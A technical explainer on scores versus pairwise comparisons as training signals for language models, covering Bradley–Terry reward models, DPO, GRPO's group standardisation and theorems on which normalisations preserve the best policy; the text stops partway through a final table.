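# Scores or comparisons as the training signal for language models, and how normalising scores changes what is learned

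## How judgments of answers become a training signal

A large language model is first trained to predict text. Developers then train it further to make its answers more useful, more accurate or safer, so they need a measure of which answers are good. This measure comes from an *evaluator*, which can be a human rater, a program that checks the answer, or another language model. An evaluator can score a single answer, for example 7 out of 10, or pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Researchers have trained language models on both kinds of judgment and still disagree about which works better. Scores raise a further problem because most training methods rescale them before use, and some rescalings change which behaviour the training rewards.

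Researchers call the model under training the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The policy is a probability distribution over answers, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Training adjusts these probabilities to make good answers more likely and bad ones less likely.

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) divides the preparation for such an update into three stages. A model produces candidate answers, an evaluator judges them, and the developer puts the judgments into a form that an optimiser can use: a number for each answer, a pair with a winner and a loser, or a ranked group. In the last stage, the developer can choose how much of the evaluator's judgment to keep. If two answers score 8 and 6, the developer can keep both numbers, only the gap of 2, or only the fact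 that the first answer won.

### One answer or two, how much or only which

"Scores or comparisons" combines two distinctions. A judgment is absolute if it concerns a single answer and relative if it concerns two answers to the same prompt. It is *ordinal* if it gives only an order and *cardinal* if it also gives the size of differences. Absolute and relative judgments can each be ordinal or cardinal, and all four combinations exist.

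| | Ordinal (only which) | Cardinal (how much) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute (one answer) | Thumbs up or thumbs down | Score from 1 to 10 |
| Relative (two answers) | Binary comparison: "A is better" | Graded comparison: "A is much better" |

The format of a rating form doesn't reliably show whether it collects ratings or comparisons. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert points out that a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" is a comparison, even though it yields a single integer, as a rating does. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at the chipmaker Nvidia collected both ratings and graded comparisons for the same answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators rated each of two answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and several other attributes. They then said whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better than the other, with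 no option for a tie.

A 1–10 score is cardinal only if the step from 3 to 4 represents the same difference in quality as the step from 8 to 9. The scale doesn't guarantee that these steps are equal, but methods that average or subtract scores assume they are.

Converting scores into comparisons, or comparisons into scores, also loses information. Two scores imply only a coarse comparison, because an annotator can give both answers a 3 and still prefer one, as Wang and colleagues note. A comparison doesn't show how good either answer is. The winner may be wrong, since, as Lambert stresses, it only has to be better than the alternative on the screen.

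### Comparisons and the reward model

Comparisons became the default largely because people found them easier to give. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games by showing people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asking which they preferred. The paper reported that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

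They also ran a test in which a program with access to the true reward, rather than a person, supplied either comparisons or exact totals. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better even though the totals contained no error, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much that the totals were hard to fit. On the Atari games, where the researchers had clipped rewards to little more than their sign, neither signal was consistently better. So part of the early case against scores rested on the scale of the rewards rather than on human unreliability.

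At OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) brought the approach to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Their raters picked the best of four texts. In early trials, raters had struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when giving absolute scores, and tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Most later work also used comparisons. Lambert describes training on rankings as common practice, with ratings often kept as supplementary information.

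A pile of comparisons is not yet something a policy can maximise. The usual next step is to train a *reward model*, which outputs a score for any answer, including answers that no human has judged. This takes an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the *Bradley–Terry model*, from a 1952 statistics paper, supplies one:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

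The left side is the chance that the evaluator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the answer with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

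Training then looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. For a comparison in which the evaluator preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is large when the reward model scores the losing answer above the winning one, and it shrinks towards zero as the winning answer's lead grows. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a single number.

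The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. A developer could add 100 to the reward of every answer to one prompt, and leave the rewards for other prompts unchanged, without changing any predicted choice. A reward of 3 on one prompt therefore may not mean the same quality as a reward of 3 on another. The fitted rewards are still cardinal, even though each binary comparison is ordinal, because the model uses an assumed logistic curve to convert how often evaluators choose one answer over another into the size of the gap between the two rewards.

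Developers who collect graded comparisons commonly discard the grade and keep only which response won. Two variants of the loss use the grade. Let $m$ be 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", and let $r_w$ and $r_l$ be the rewards of the winner and loser. The margin loss, which Meta used for Llama 2, is $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$. It pushes the winner's reward further ahead when the grade is higher. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing its benefit diminish with scale. Wang and colleagues instead multiply the loss by the grade, giving $-m \log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, so a "much better" pair counts as though it appeared three times in the data. This version makes no assumption about how far apart the two rewards should end up.

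Scores need no theory of choice. If the evaluator gave answer $y$ the score $s$, a reward model can learn to predict it with the squared error of ordinary regression:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2$$

Here the level of the predictions matters as well as the gaps between them, because adding 100 to every prediction would make the loss very large. Each example needs only one answer.

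### From rewards to a new policy

With a reward in hand, the obvious aim would be to make the average reward as high as possible. Unchecked, that tends to go wrong, because a reward model is accurate only on answers that resemble its training data, and the policy can drift away from those. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the policy as it stood before this stage of training:

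$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it is penalised. Ziegler and colleagues also made the penalty part of the task. Their raters judged style, while the penalty was relied on to keep the text coherent and on topic.

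This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy, $\pi^*$, gives each answer its probability under the reference model multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities sum to 1. We can check this by solving the formula for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

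Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by 1. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy favours the better answer by about 73 to 27. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are $e^{10}$ to 1, or roughly 22,000 to 1. The reward difference affects the odds only through its ratio to $\beta$, so scaling up the rewards has the same effect as weakening the penalty. Adding a constant to every reward for one prompt has no effect, because it multiplies $Z(x)$ and each answer's unnormalised probability by the same factor.

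The formula describes the target, but computing it directly is impractical because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. The standard method was reinforcement learning with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that repeatedly samples answers from the policy, scores them and adjusts the probabilities in small steps.

### Why DPO needs pairs

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) skips both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the solution around to express the reward through the policy:

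$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

They then put this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss, with the policy under training in place of $\pi^*$. The loss contains only the difference between two rewards. Both answers belong to the same prompt and so have the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, which disappears in the subtraction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

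The log-ratio $h(y)$ is easy to compute and measures how far the policy has raised or lowered the probability of $y$ compared with the reference model. Each training step raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, and does so more strongly the more the loser's log-ratio exceeds the winner's.

With a single scored answer there is nothing to subtract, so the unknown $\log Z(x)$ stays in the equation. One could estimate $Z(x)$ by averaging $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers sampled from the reference model, but rare answers with very high rewards dominate that average. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre calculated in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) that for normally distributed rewards and $\beta = 0.1$, a usable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples.

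One way around this obstacle is REBEL, which keeps the pair but uses its scores, fitting the difference between the two log-ratios to the difference between the two rewards. Its signal is therefore both relative and cardinal. Another is *KTO* (2024), which handles thumbs up and down by training on single answers that users marked as desirable or undesirable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes KTO as comparing an answer's log-ratio with a running baseline, the policy's average divergence from the reference model, instead of with a second answer. Training pushes the log-ratios of approved answers above the baseline and those of rejected answers below it.

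Matrenok and colleagues instead replace the score with its *quantile*, the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. If raw scores vary continuously, the quantiles of the reference model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original scale, and the constant is exactly $Z = \beta(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$. DPO needs pairs to cancel this constant, which is no evidence that comparisons contain more information than scores. Matrenok and colleagues argue that scores contain more.

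### Why scores returned

Developers returned to scores as they adopted evaluators that could produce them easily. In mathematics and programming, a short program can judge the answers. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the usual reward for a maths problem as 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the correct one and 0 otherwise. For code, the reward can be the share of tests it passes. Converting such scores into pairwise comparisons loses information. A program that passes nine tests out of ten beats both one that passes eight and one that passes none, and a binary comparison records the same win in each case.

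Checks of this kind need a known correct result, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes, and most requests to a chatbot have none. Rubrics make it possible to score answers to some of these requests. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used language models to write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt from a reference answer, and to label each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

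*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common way to turn such a list into a reward. A language model makes only a yes-or-no decision on each criterion, so the differences in how much criteria count come entirely from their weights. The answer earns the absolute value of the weight for every desirable criterion it meets and every undesirable one it avoids, and dividing by the sum of all the absolute weights puts the result between 0 and 1. For example, a medical answer might be judged on three criteria: whether it states the right dose (weight 5), warns of an interaction (weight 3), and invents a source (weight −2). An answer that gets the dose right, omits the warning and invents nothing earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

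A language model acting as a *judge* can also produce a score more directly. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes generative reward models that write a critique of an answer and then derive a score from it. Judges can compare answers too, but scoring is more convenient when there are many. Scoring 64 answers takes 64 judgments, while comparing every pair would take 2,016.

### GRPO and the rescaling of scores

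*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), works with just such groups of scored answers. PPO trains a second large network to predict how much reward to expect, as a baseline against which to judge each answer. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. The loop runs as follows:

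1. Draw a batch of prompts and keep a frozen copy of the current policy.
2. Sample a group of $G$ answers to each prompt from the frozen copy. DeepSeek used 64.
3. Have the evaluator score every answer, which gives raw rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
4. Compute each answer's *advantage*, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$, using the mean and standard deviation of that prompt's group.
5. Give every token (word or word fragment) of answer $i$ the advantage $A_i$, then update the policy. A positive advantage raises the tokens' probabilities and a negative one lowers them. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far in one update, and a KL penalty, with $\beta = 0.04$ in DeepSeek's experiments, holds the policy near the reference model.
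6. Return to step 1 with the updated policy.

DeepSeek also tried an iterative version that periodically retrains the reward model on the policy's newer answers and resets the reference model to the current policy.

Step 4 makes an absolute score relative. *GRRM* (2026) emphasises that GRPO reinforces an answer only if it beats its group's average. A mediocre answer therefore becomes more likely if the rest of its group is bad, and a good answer becomes less likely if the rest is excellent. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the evaluator's scores for that prompt.

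Before GRPO, Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model's output to mean 0 and variance 1, using the same shift and scale for all prompts. GRPO computes a new shift and scale for each group of answers. Other methods use different rules, and the table defines the main ones and applies them to an invented group of four answers.

| Name | Definition | Result for the four answers |
|---|---|---|
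| Raw reward | The evaluator's score before any rescaling | 2, 5, 6, 9 |
| Centring | Subtract the average reward of the answers to the same prompt | −3.5, −0.5, 0.5, 3.5 |
| Group standardisation | Centre, then divide by the standard deviation of the rewards for the same prompt (here 2.5) | −1.4, −0.2, 0.2, 1.4 |
| Rank reward | A reward that depends only on the answer's place in the order of its group | −1, −0.33, 0.33, 1 |
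| Quantile reward | The share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher | 0.20, 0.70, 0.80, 0.99, if those are the shares |

The rank rewards here follow *RankBuffer* (2026), which spaces ranks evenly from −1 to 1. If the best answer had scored 90 instead of 9, its rank reward would still be 1. A quantile reward also ignores the spacing of raw scores within a group, but it compares each answer with those of the fixed reference model, so all four answers can earn a high quantile if the policy has improved. Developers can also combine these steps. For example, *RankBuffer* adds a small reward for correct formatting to its rank rewards, then applies GRPO's group standardisation. *GOPO* (2026) computes advantages from ranks instead of standardised scores, for tasks where no program can check the answer.

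*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that when a group has only two answers, group standardisation always gives the better answer an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, whatever their scores. Scores of 9 and 2 produce the same advantages as scores of 6 and 5, so standardisation reduces the evaluator's cardinal scores to binary comparisons before they reach the policy.

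## What comparisons and scores can reveal in theory

Replacing scores of 9 and 2 with "the first answer won" leaves enough information to pick the better answer to that prompt, but it may not leave enough for training. The same network answers every prompt, so an update that improves some answers can worsen others. Choosing between two updates therefore requires knowing how much better or worse each answer becomes. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that binary comparisons of answers can't always provide this information, however many a developer collects.

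### Two sets of preferences, one dataset

Their theorem concerns preferences over whole models. A developer can reach several feasible models by training and prefers some of them to others. The dataset contains only binary comparisons between answers to the same prompt. An algorithm takes the dataset and the set of feasible models and returns one model. The theorem states that no algorithm returns the most preferred model for every feasible set and every possible preference. The proof needs only two models:

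1. Let models A and B behave identically except on two prompts. A gives the better answer to one of them and B gives the better answer to the other.
2. Imagine two developers who agree on which answer is better for every prompt but weigh the prompts differently. One prefers A overall and the other prefers B.
3. Both developers make exactly the same comparisons, so they produce identical datasets.
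4. Given identical data and the same two models, the algorithm must return the same model to both developers. One of them gets the wrong model.

More data doesn't help, because step 3 holds for any number of comparisons.

Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the problem with three prompts. Model A fixes a dangerous medical error, which they value at 100. Model B improves the style of the other two answers, which they value at 0.2 each. The table adds an invented second developer who cares little about the medical prompt.

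| Prompt | Better model | Gain, first developer | Gain, second developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | A | 100 | 0.1 |
| First matter of style | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second matter of style | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All three | B wins two of three | A is better by 99.6 | B is better by 0.3 |

Counting wins selects B for both developers, which is a serious mistake for the first.

In the proof, the two developers in step 2 agree even about gambles between answers to the same prompt, such as whether a mediocre answer is better than a coin toss between an excellent one and a terrible one. They can therefore agree on the relative sizes of all the differences within each prompt and still disagree about how much a difference on one prompt matters compared with a difference on another. The theorem therefore applies to scores too, unless a point is worth the same on every prompt.

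Whitfill and Slocum doubt that ordinary rating scales meet this condition, so they asked people how much they would pay for the better answer. They prove that if these amounts are accurate and cover every pair, maximising the average reward finds the best feasible model. Each amount is a graded comparison between two answers, so the theorem is a case against binary data but not against comparing answers.

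How much better one answer is than another matters only when training has to trade off some prompts against others. If training could produce a model that gave the best answer to every prompt, the order of the answers would be enough to identify it. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons through a DPO run and found that the loss ended higher than it began on 27% of them, although the average fell. Held-out losses can rise for other reasons, so this doesn't show that training had to do worse on some prompts to improve on others.

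Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, which looks like the opposite view. They have in mind a reward model that picks out the good answers when the language model is in use, and they are right about choosing the best of several answers to one prompt. The theorem applies when a developer uses the same rewards to decide which prompts should improve at the expense of others.

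### Can choice frequencies reveal strength?

The developers in the proof always make the same choice when shown the same pair of answers. Real evaluators sometimes choose differently, and the Bradley–Terry model infers reward gaps from how often they choose each answer. Under the model's assumptions, one can therefore correctly object to the theorem that enough noisy comparisons do reveal how strong a preference is. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that many Bradley–Terry comparisons of each pair by one person would recover that person's utilities, up to a constant.

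Preference datasets typically contain only one comparison of any given pair, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, and a single choice can't show how often one answer would be preferred to the other. Sun and colleagues note that a dataset with $N$ answers often has only $N/2$ comparisons, while estimating $N$ separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of $N \log N$. By contrast, the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 language models, so each model appeared in more than 26,000 on average.

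A reward model can partly make up for the lack of repeated judgments by generalising. It learns a function of the text's features rather than a separate score for each answer, so judgments of similar pairs stand in for repeated judgments of the same pair. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network's predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones, given enough data and a sufficiently smooth true reward. The lack of repetition is therefore a practical obstacle that more data can reduce.

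Whitfill and Slocum raise another problem, which more data would not solve. Suppose one pair of answers differs only by an obvious spelling mistake, while in another pair one answer gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns both improvements about the same reward gap.

The trouble comes from the assumption, set out by Sun and colleagues, that each annotator judges an answer's quality with some personal error, and that the difference between the errors on two answers follows the same logistic distribution for every prompt. If the spread of the errors varies by prompt, the chance of choosing the better answer is $\sigma(\text{gap}/\text{spread})$, where the gap is the difference in quality. A gap of 0.2 with a spread of 0.04 gives $\sigma(5)$, or 99.3%, and so does a gap of 100 with a spread of 20. Choice frequencies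 therefore measure how easily evaluators can tell two answers apart, not how much the difference matters.

Even when the spread is constant, it is hard to estimate the size of a gap from near-unanimous choices. A gap of 5 produces 99.3% agreement and a gap of 10 produces 99.995%. Telling these apart with any confidence would take several hundred judgments of the same pair.

### When the evaluators are different people

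Whitfill and Slocum assume that all the data express one developer's preferences. If evaluators want different things, choice frequencies also mix how strongly people prefer an answer with how many prefer it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that win rates can then fail to identify the answer with the higher average reward, even with one prompt and two answers.

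For example, suppose a third of users prefer the first answer by 3.2 and two thirds prefer the second by 1. If each user chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, the first answer wins 50% of comparisons, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. Yet its average advantage is $(3.2 - 1 - 1)/3 = 0.4$. The logistic curve flattens out, so the win rate rises less than proportionally with the strength of a preference.

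Gölz and colleagues calculate how much this can cost. They let utilities range from 0 to 1 and let each user choose $y$ over $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\eta[u(y) - u(y')])$, where $\eta$ sets how sharply choices follow utilities. If each user gives only one comparison, then for any training method there is some population for which the best achievable average utility exceeds the method's own by a factor of at least

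$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}$$

With $\eta = 5$, the worst-case factor is about 2.5, and it grows with $\eta$ because sharper choices contain less information about strength of preference. A typical population may lose much less. For large $\eta$ and no KL penalty, the usual reward-model approach has a worst-case factor of at least about $\eta$, twice the minimum for any method. Nash learning from human feedback attains this minimum. It uses no reward model and instead trains a policy to win at least half of its comparisons against any other policy.

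Different questions could recover some of the lost information without asking for scores. Halpern and colleagues review results showing that two comparisons per person, instead of one, can identify the full distribution of preferences in a population if those preferences have a suitable mathematical form. The time a person takes to choose can also indicate how strong their preference is.

### When comparing beats scoring

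The argument so far supports using cardinal data only if evaluators can supply it accurately. A developer with a limited budget also has to ask whether $n$ comparisons or $n$ scores would give better estimates of quality.

A direct comparison can be more accurate than one derived from scores if people have a more reliable way to compare two items than scoring both and subtracting. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) make this point in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, in response to a standard argument from information theory. The argument is that comparisons can never be the better source, because subtracting two scores gives a comparison and processing data can't add information. They object that this assumes people compare items by silently scoring both and subtracting.

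They tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each of seven experiments had 100 workers, randomly assigned either to give numbers or to pick the larger or better of two items. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both groups, with a tie as half an error. The table gives the revised results from *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015).

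| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Age from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Relevance of search results* | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
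| Quality of advertising taglines* | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

*These tasks have no correct answer, so "error" is the rate at which workers disagreed with each other.

Comparing produced fewer errors than scoring in six of the seven tasks, but the gap exceeded four percentage points only for circles and piano notes. The gap for distances was much larger in the 2014 version, which put the scoring error at 46%, than in the revision. Comparing was faster in all seven tasks. Part of the time saved may come from the design, since workers who compared saw the questions in pairs and so may have given fewer answers.

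Lower noise doesn't settle the matter, because a binary comparison yields at most one bit of information and a score can yield more. To weigh the two, Shah and colleagues suppose that each of $d$ items has a true quality between $-B$ and $B$. A score equals the quality plus random noise with standard deviation $s_{\text{score}}$. A comparison records the sign of the difference between two qualities after adding noise with standard deviation $s_{\text{comp}}$. The evaluators make $n$ judgments, spread evenly over the items or over all possible pairs. In the worst case, the best possible estimates have these average squared errors per item:

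$$E_{\text{score}} = s_{\text{score}}^2\,\frac{d}{n}, \qquad c_1\, s_{\text{comp}}^2\,\frac{d}{n} \;\le\; E_{\text{comp}} \;\le\; c_2\, s_{\text{comp}}^2\,\frac{d}{n}$$

Each item receives $n/d$ scores, and averaging them divides the noise variance by $n/d$. With comparisons, the evaluators also make $n$ judgments about $d$ unknown qualities, and the error shrinks at the same rate, so the factor $d/n$ cancels when we compare the two errors. Comparing is better if $c_2 s_{\text{comp}}^2 < s_{\text{score}}^2$, and scoring is better if $c_1 s_{\text{comp}}^2 > s_{\text{score}}^2$. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend only on $B$ and $s_{\text{comp}}$, so these conditions don't change with the number of items, provided there are enough judgments for the bounds to apply. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise in each format with a small pilot on items with known answers before choosing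 a format.

The theorem barely narrows down where the threshold lies, though. With the constants in the 2014 version and $B = s_{\text{comp}} = 1$, scores must be about 100 times as noisy as comparisons before it guarantees that comparing is better, and less than about 1/200 as noisy before it guarantees that scoring is better. Every realistic case falls in between, and Shah and colleagues leave the exact boundary open.

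Their data are more useful in practice. For three of the tasks, they repeatedly drew five workers from each group and estimated the true values from the workers' answers. Comparisons gave a much lower squared error than scores for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and a somewhat lower one for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling mistakes, where the two formats were almost equally noisy, the errors were nearly the same (0.358 against 0.350). Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks.

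The analysis also requires a chain of comparisons linking every item to every other, because unconnected groups of items can't be placed on a common scale. Language-model datasets lack such a chain because annotators normally compare only answers to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues propose also comparing answers to different prompts, which would provide the links. But these comparisons might not supply the exchange rate missing from Whitfill and Slocum's example. A person can judge that a medical answer is better than a poem without saying whether improving the medical answer matters more than improving the poem.

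### Ratings and comparisons with the same bias

Shah and colleagues model noise but not systematic bias. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds bias to a one-step decision problem in which a policy sees a prompt, picks an answer and receives a reward. The raters' average scores keep the answers in the correct order but distort the gaps between them. For example, an answer with a true reward of $r$ between 0 and 1 might receive an average rating of $r^2$. Answers worth 0.1 and 0.2 then get average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, which shrinks the gap from 0.1 to 0.03 and makes it harder to detect through the noise.

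This bias slows learning. With the squared ratings, the policy's shortfall from the best possible reward can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of ratings, so halving it takes 16 times as many. With $n$ unbiased Bradley–Terry comparisons, the shortfall shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as many. Ratings can perform even worse when the data cover few of the possible answers and the noise has heavy tails. A few ratings of rarely sampled answers that are high by chance can mislead a standard cautious algorithm, and in some problems its shortfall never disappears.

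That contest is uneven, because the raters are biased and the people making comparisons are not. Ji and colleagues therefore give both the same bias, so that choices follow the distorted rewards too. For one prompt with two answers and distorted rewards between 0 and 1, they derive

$$\frac{n_{\text{rate}}}{n_{\text{comp}}} < \frac{s^2}{4}$$

where $n_{\text{rate}}$ and $n_{\text{comp}}$ are the numbers of ratings and comparisons needed to find the better answer with a given confidence, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the rating noise. By this formula, ratings need fewer samples whenever $s$ is at most 2, twice the full range of the rewards.

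The constant favours ratings too much, because the proof relies on approximate bounds for both sample sizes. Suppose the gap $\Delta$ is small. With $n$ ratings split between the answers, the difference between the average ratings has mean $\Delta$ and standard deviation $2s/\sqrt{n}$. With $n$ comparisons, the better answer's win rate exceeds one half by about $\Delta/4$, with standard deviation $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. Dividing each mean by its standard deviation gives $\Delta\sqrt{n}/(2s)$ for ratings and $\Delta\sqrt{n}/2$ for comparisons, so ratings need fewer samples only if $s$ is below 1. This doesn't change the main conclusion that comparisons have no built-in advantage. If they work better in practice, the likely reason is that people make them with less bias or noise.

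### What each result assumes about evaluators

The theorems seem to point in different directions partly because they assume different evaluators and set different goals.

| Result | Assumed evaluators | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Slocum | One developer with consistent preferences who makes no mistakes | The best feasible model across all prompts |
| Gölz and colleagues | Many users with different utilities, all choosing equally sharply | The highest average utility |
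| Shah and colleagues | Interchangeable people with no bias and the same noise on every item | Accurate estimates of every item's quality |
| Ji and colleagues | Interchangeable people whose bias preserves the order of answers | The best answer to each prompt |

Whitfill and Slocum count preferences as "consistent" only if they satisfy continuity, which rules out absolute priorities. A developer violates continuity if they would accept no risk of dangerous medical advice, however small, for any improvement in style. The impossibility result still holds when such developers are included, since allowing more kinds of preference only makes an algorithm's task harder. But the guarantee for willingness to pay fails, because no finite sum of money can express an absolute priority. That guarantee also assumes that people can state their valuations without error.

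Shah and colleagues' formula for scores doesn't account for some raters being harsher or more generous than others. If one person scores everything two points too high, the excess cancels when that person compares two items, but it distorts an average of scores from different people. Their theorem may therefore understate the case for using comparisons instead of scores.

Ji and colleagues assume that an evaluator's bias depends only on an answer's true reward, so two equally good answers receive the same average rating. Their model therefore excludes an evaluator who prefers a long wrong answer to a short correct one. Collecting more scores or comparisons from that evaluator makes training more likely to settle on the wrong answer.

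## Which normalisations change the best policy in theory

Suppose an evaluator scores every answer accurately and a point is worth the same on every prompt. Then the best feasible model is the one with the highest average score, but rescaling the scores before training can make a different model rank first. Whitfill and Slocum prove in an appendix which rescalings leave the top-ranked model unchanged.

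### Rescalings that preserve preferences

They value a model by the average reward of its answers to each prompt, summed over the prompts. Two rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ then rank all possible models identically exactly when

$$r_1(x,y) = a\, r_2(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0$$

The multiplier $a$ must be the same for every prompt, while the shift $b(x)$ can differ from prompt to prompt. Rescalings of this form are harmless because $a$ multiplies every model's total by the same number, and $b(x)$ adds the same amount to every model. The proof that no others are harmless has three steps:

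1. If the two rewards rank all models identically, a model's total under $r_1$ is an increasing function $f$ of its total under $r_2$.
2. Blend two models by letting a weighted coin decide which one answers. Under either reward, the blend's total is the same weighted average of the two models' totals. So $f$ must turn averages into averages, which only a straight line does, and its slope is $a$.
3. The difference $r_1 - a\,r_2$ therefore gives every model the same total. Since two models can differ in their answers to just one prompt, this difference can't vary between answers to the same prompt. All that remains is a shift $b(x)$.

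Centring subtracts the same number from the score of every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't change which policy is best. GRPO estimates that number with the group's average score, which includes the answer being scored. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that, compared with using the average of the other answers, this only multiplies the advantage by $(G-1)/G$, where $G$ is the group size, and that the factor is the same on every prompt.

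Dividing scores leaves the best policy unchanged only if the divisor is the same for all prompts. Whitfill and Slocum use the theorem to justify dividing each labeller's valuations by that labeller's standard deviation. This preserves each labeller's preferences, but it changes how much weight each labeller has once a developer pools the data. Group standardisation uses a different divisor for each prompt, so it changes the relative weight of the prompts.

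The theorem's ranking of models doesn't include a KL penalty. Whitfill and Slocum treat the penalty as a limit on which models are feasible, and under such a limit the value of $a$ doesn't matter. With an explicit penalty, the developer must also multiply $\beta$ by $a$ to keep the best policy the same.

### Three prompts under three normalisations

The table shows invented scores for four answers to each of three prompts, from worst to best, and the advantages that result.

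| Prompt | Scores | Centred | Standardised | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0, 6.1, 6.2, 6.3 | −0.15, −0.05, 0.05, 0.15 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1, −0.33, 0.33, 1 |
| B | 1, 4, 7, 10 | −4.5, −1.5, 1.5, 4.5 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1, −0.33, 0.33, 1 |
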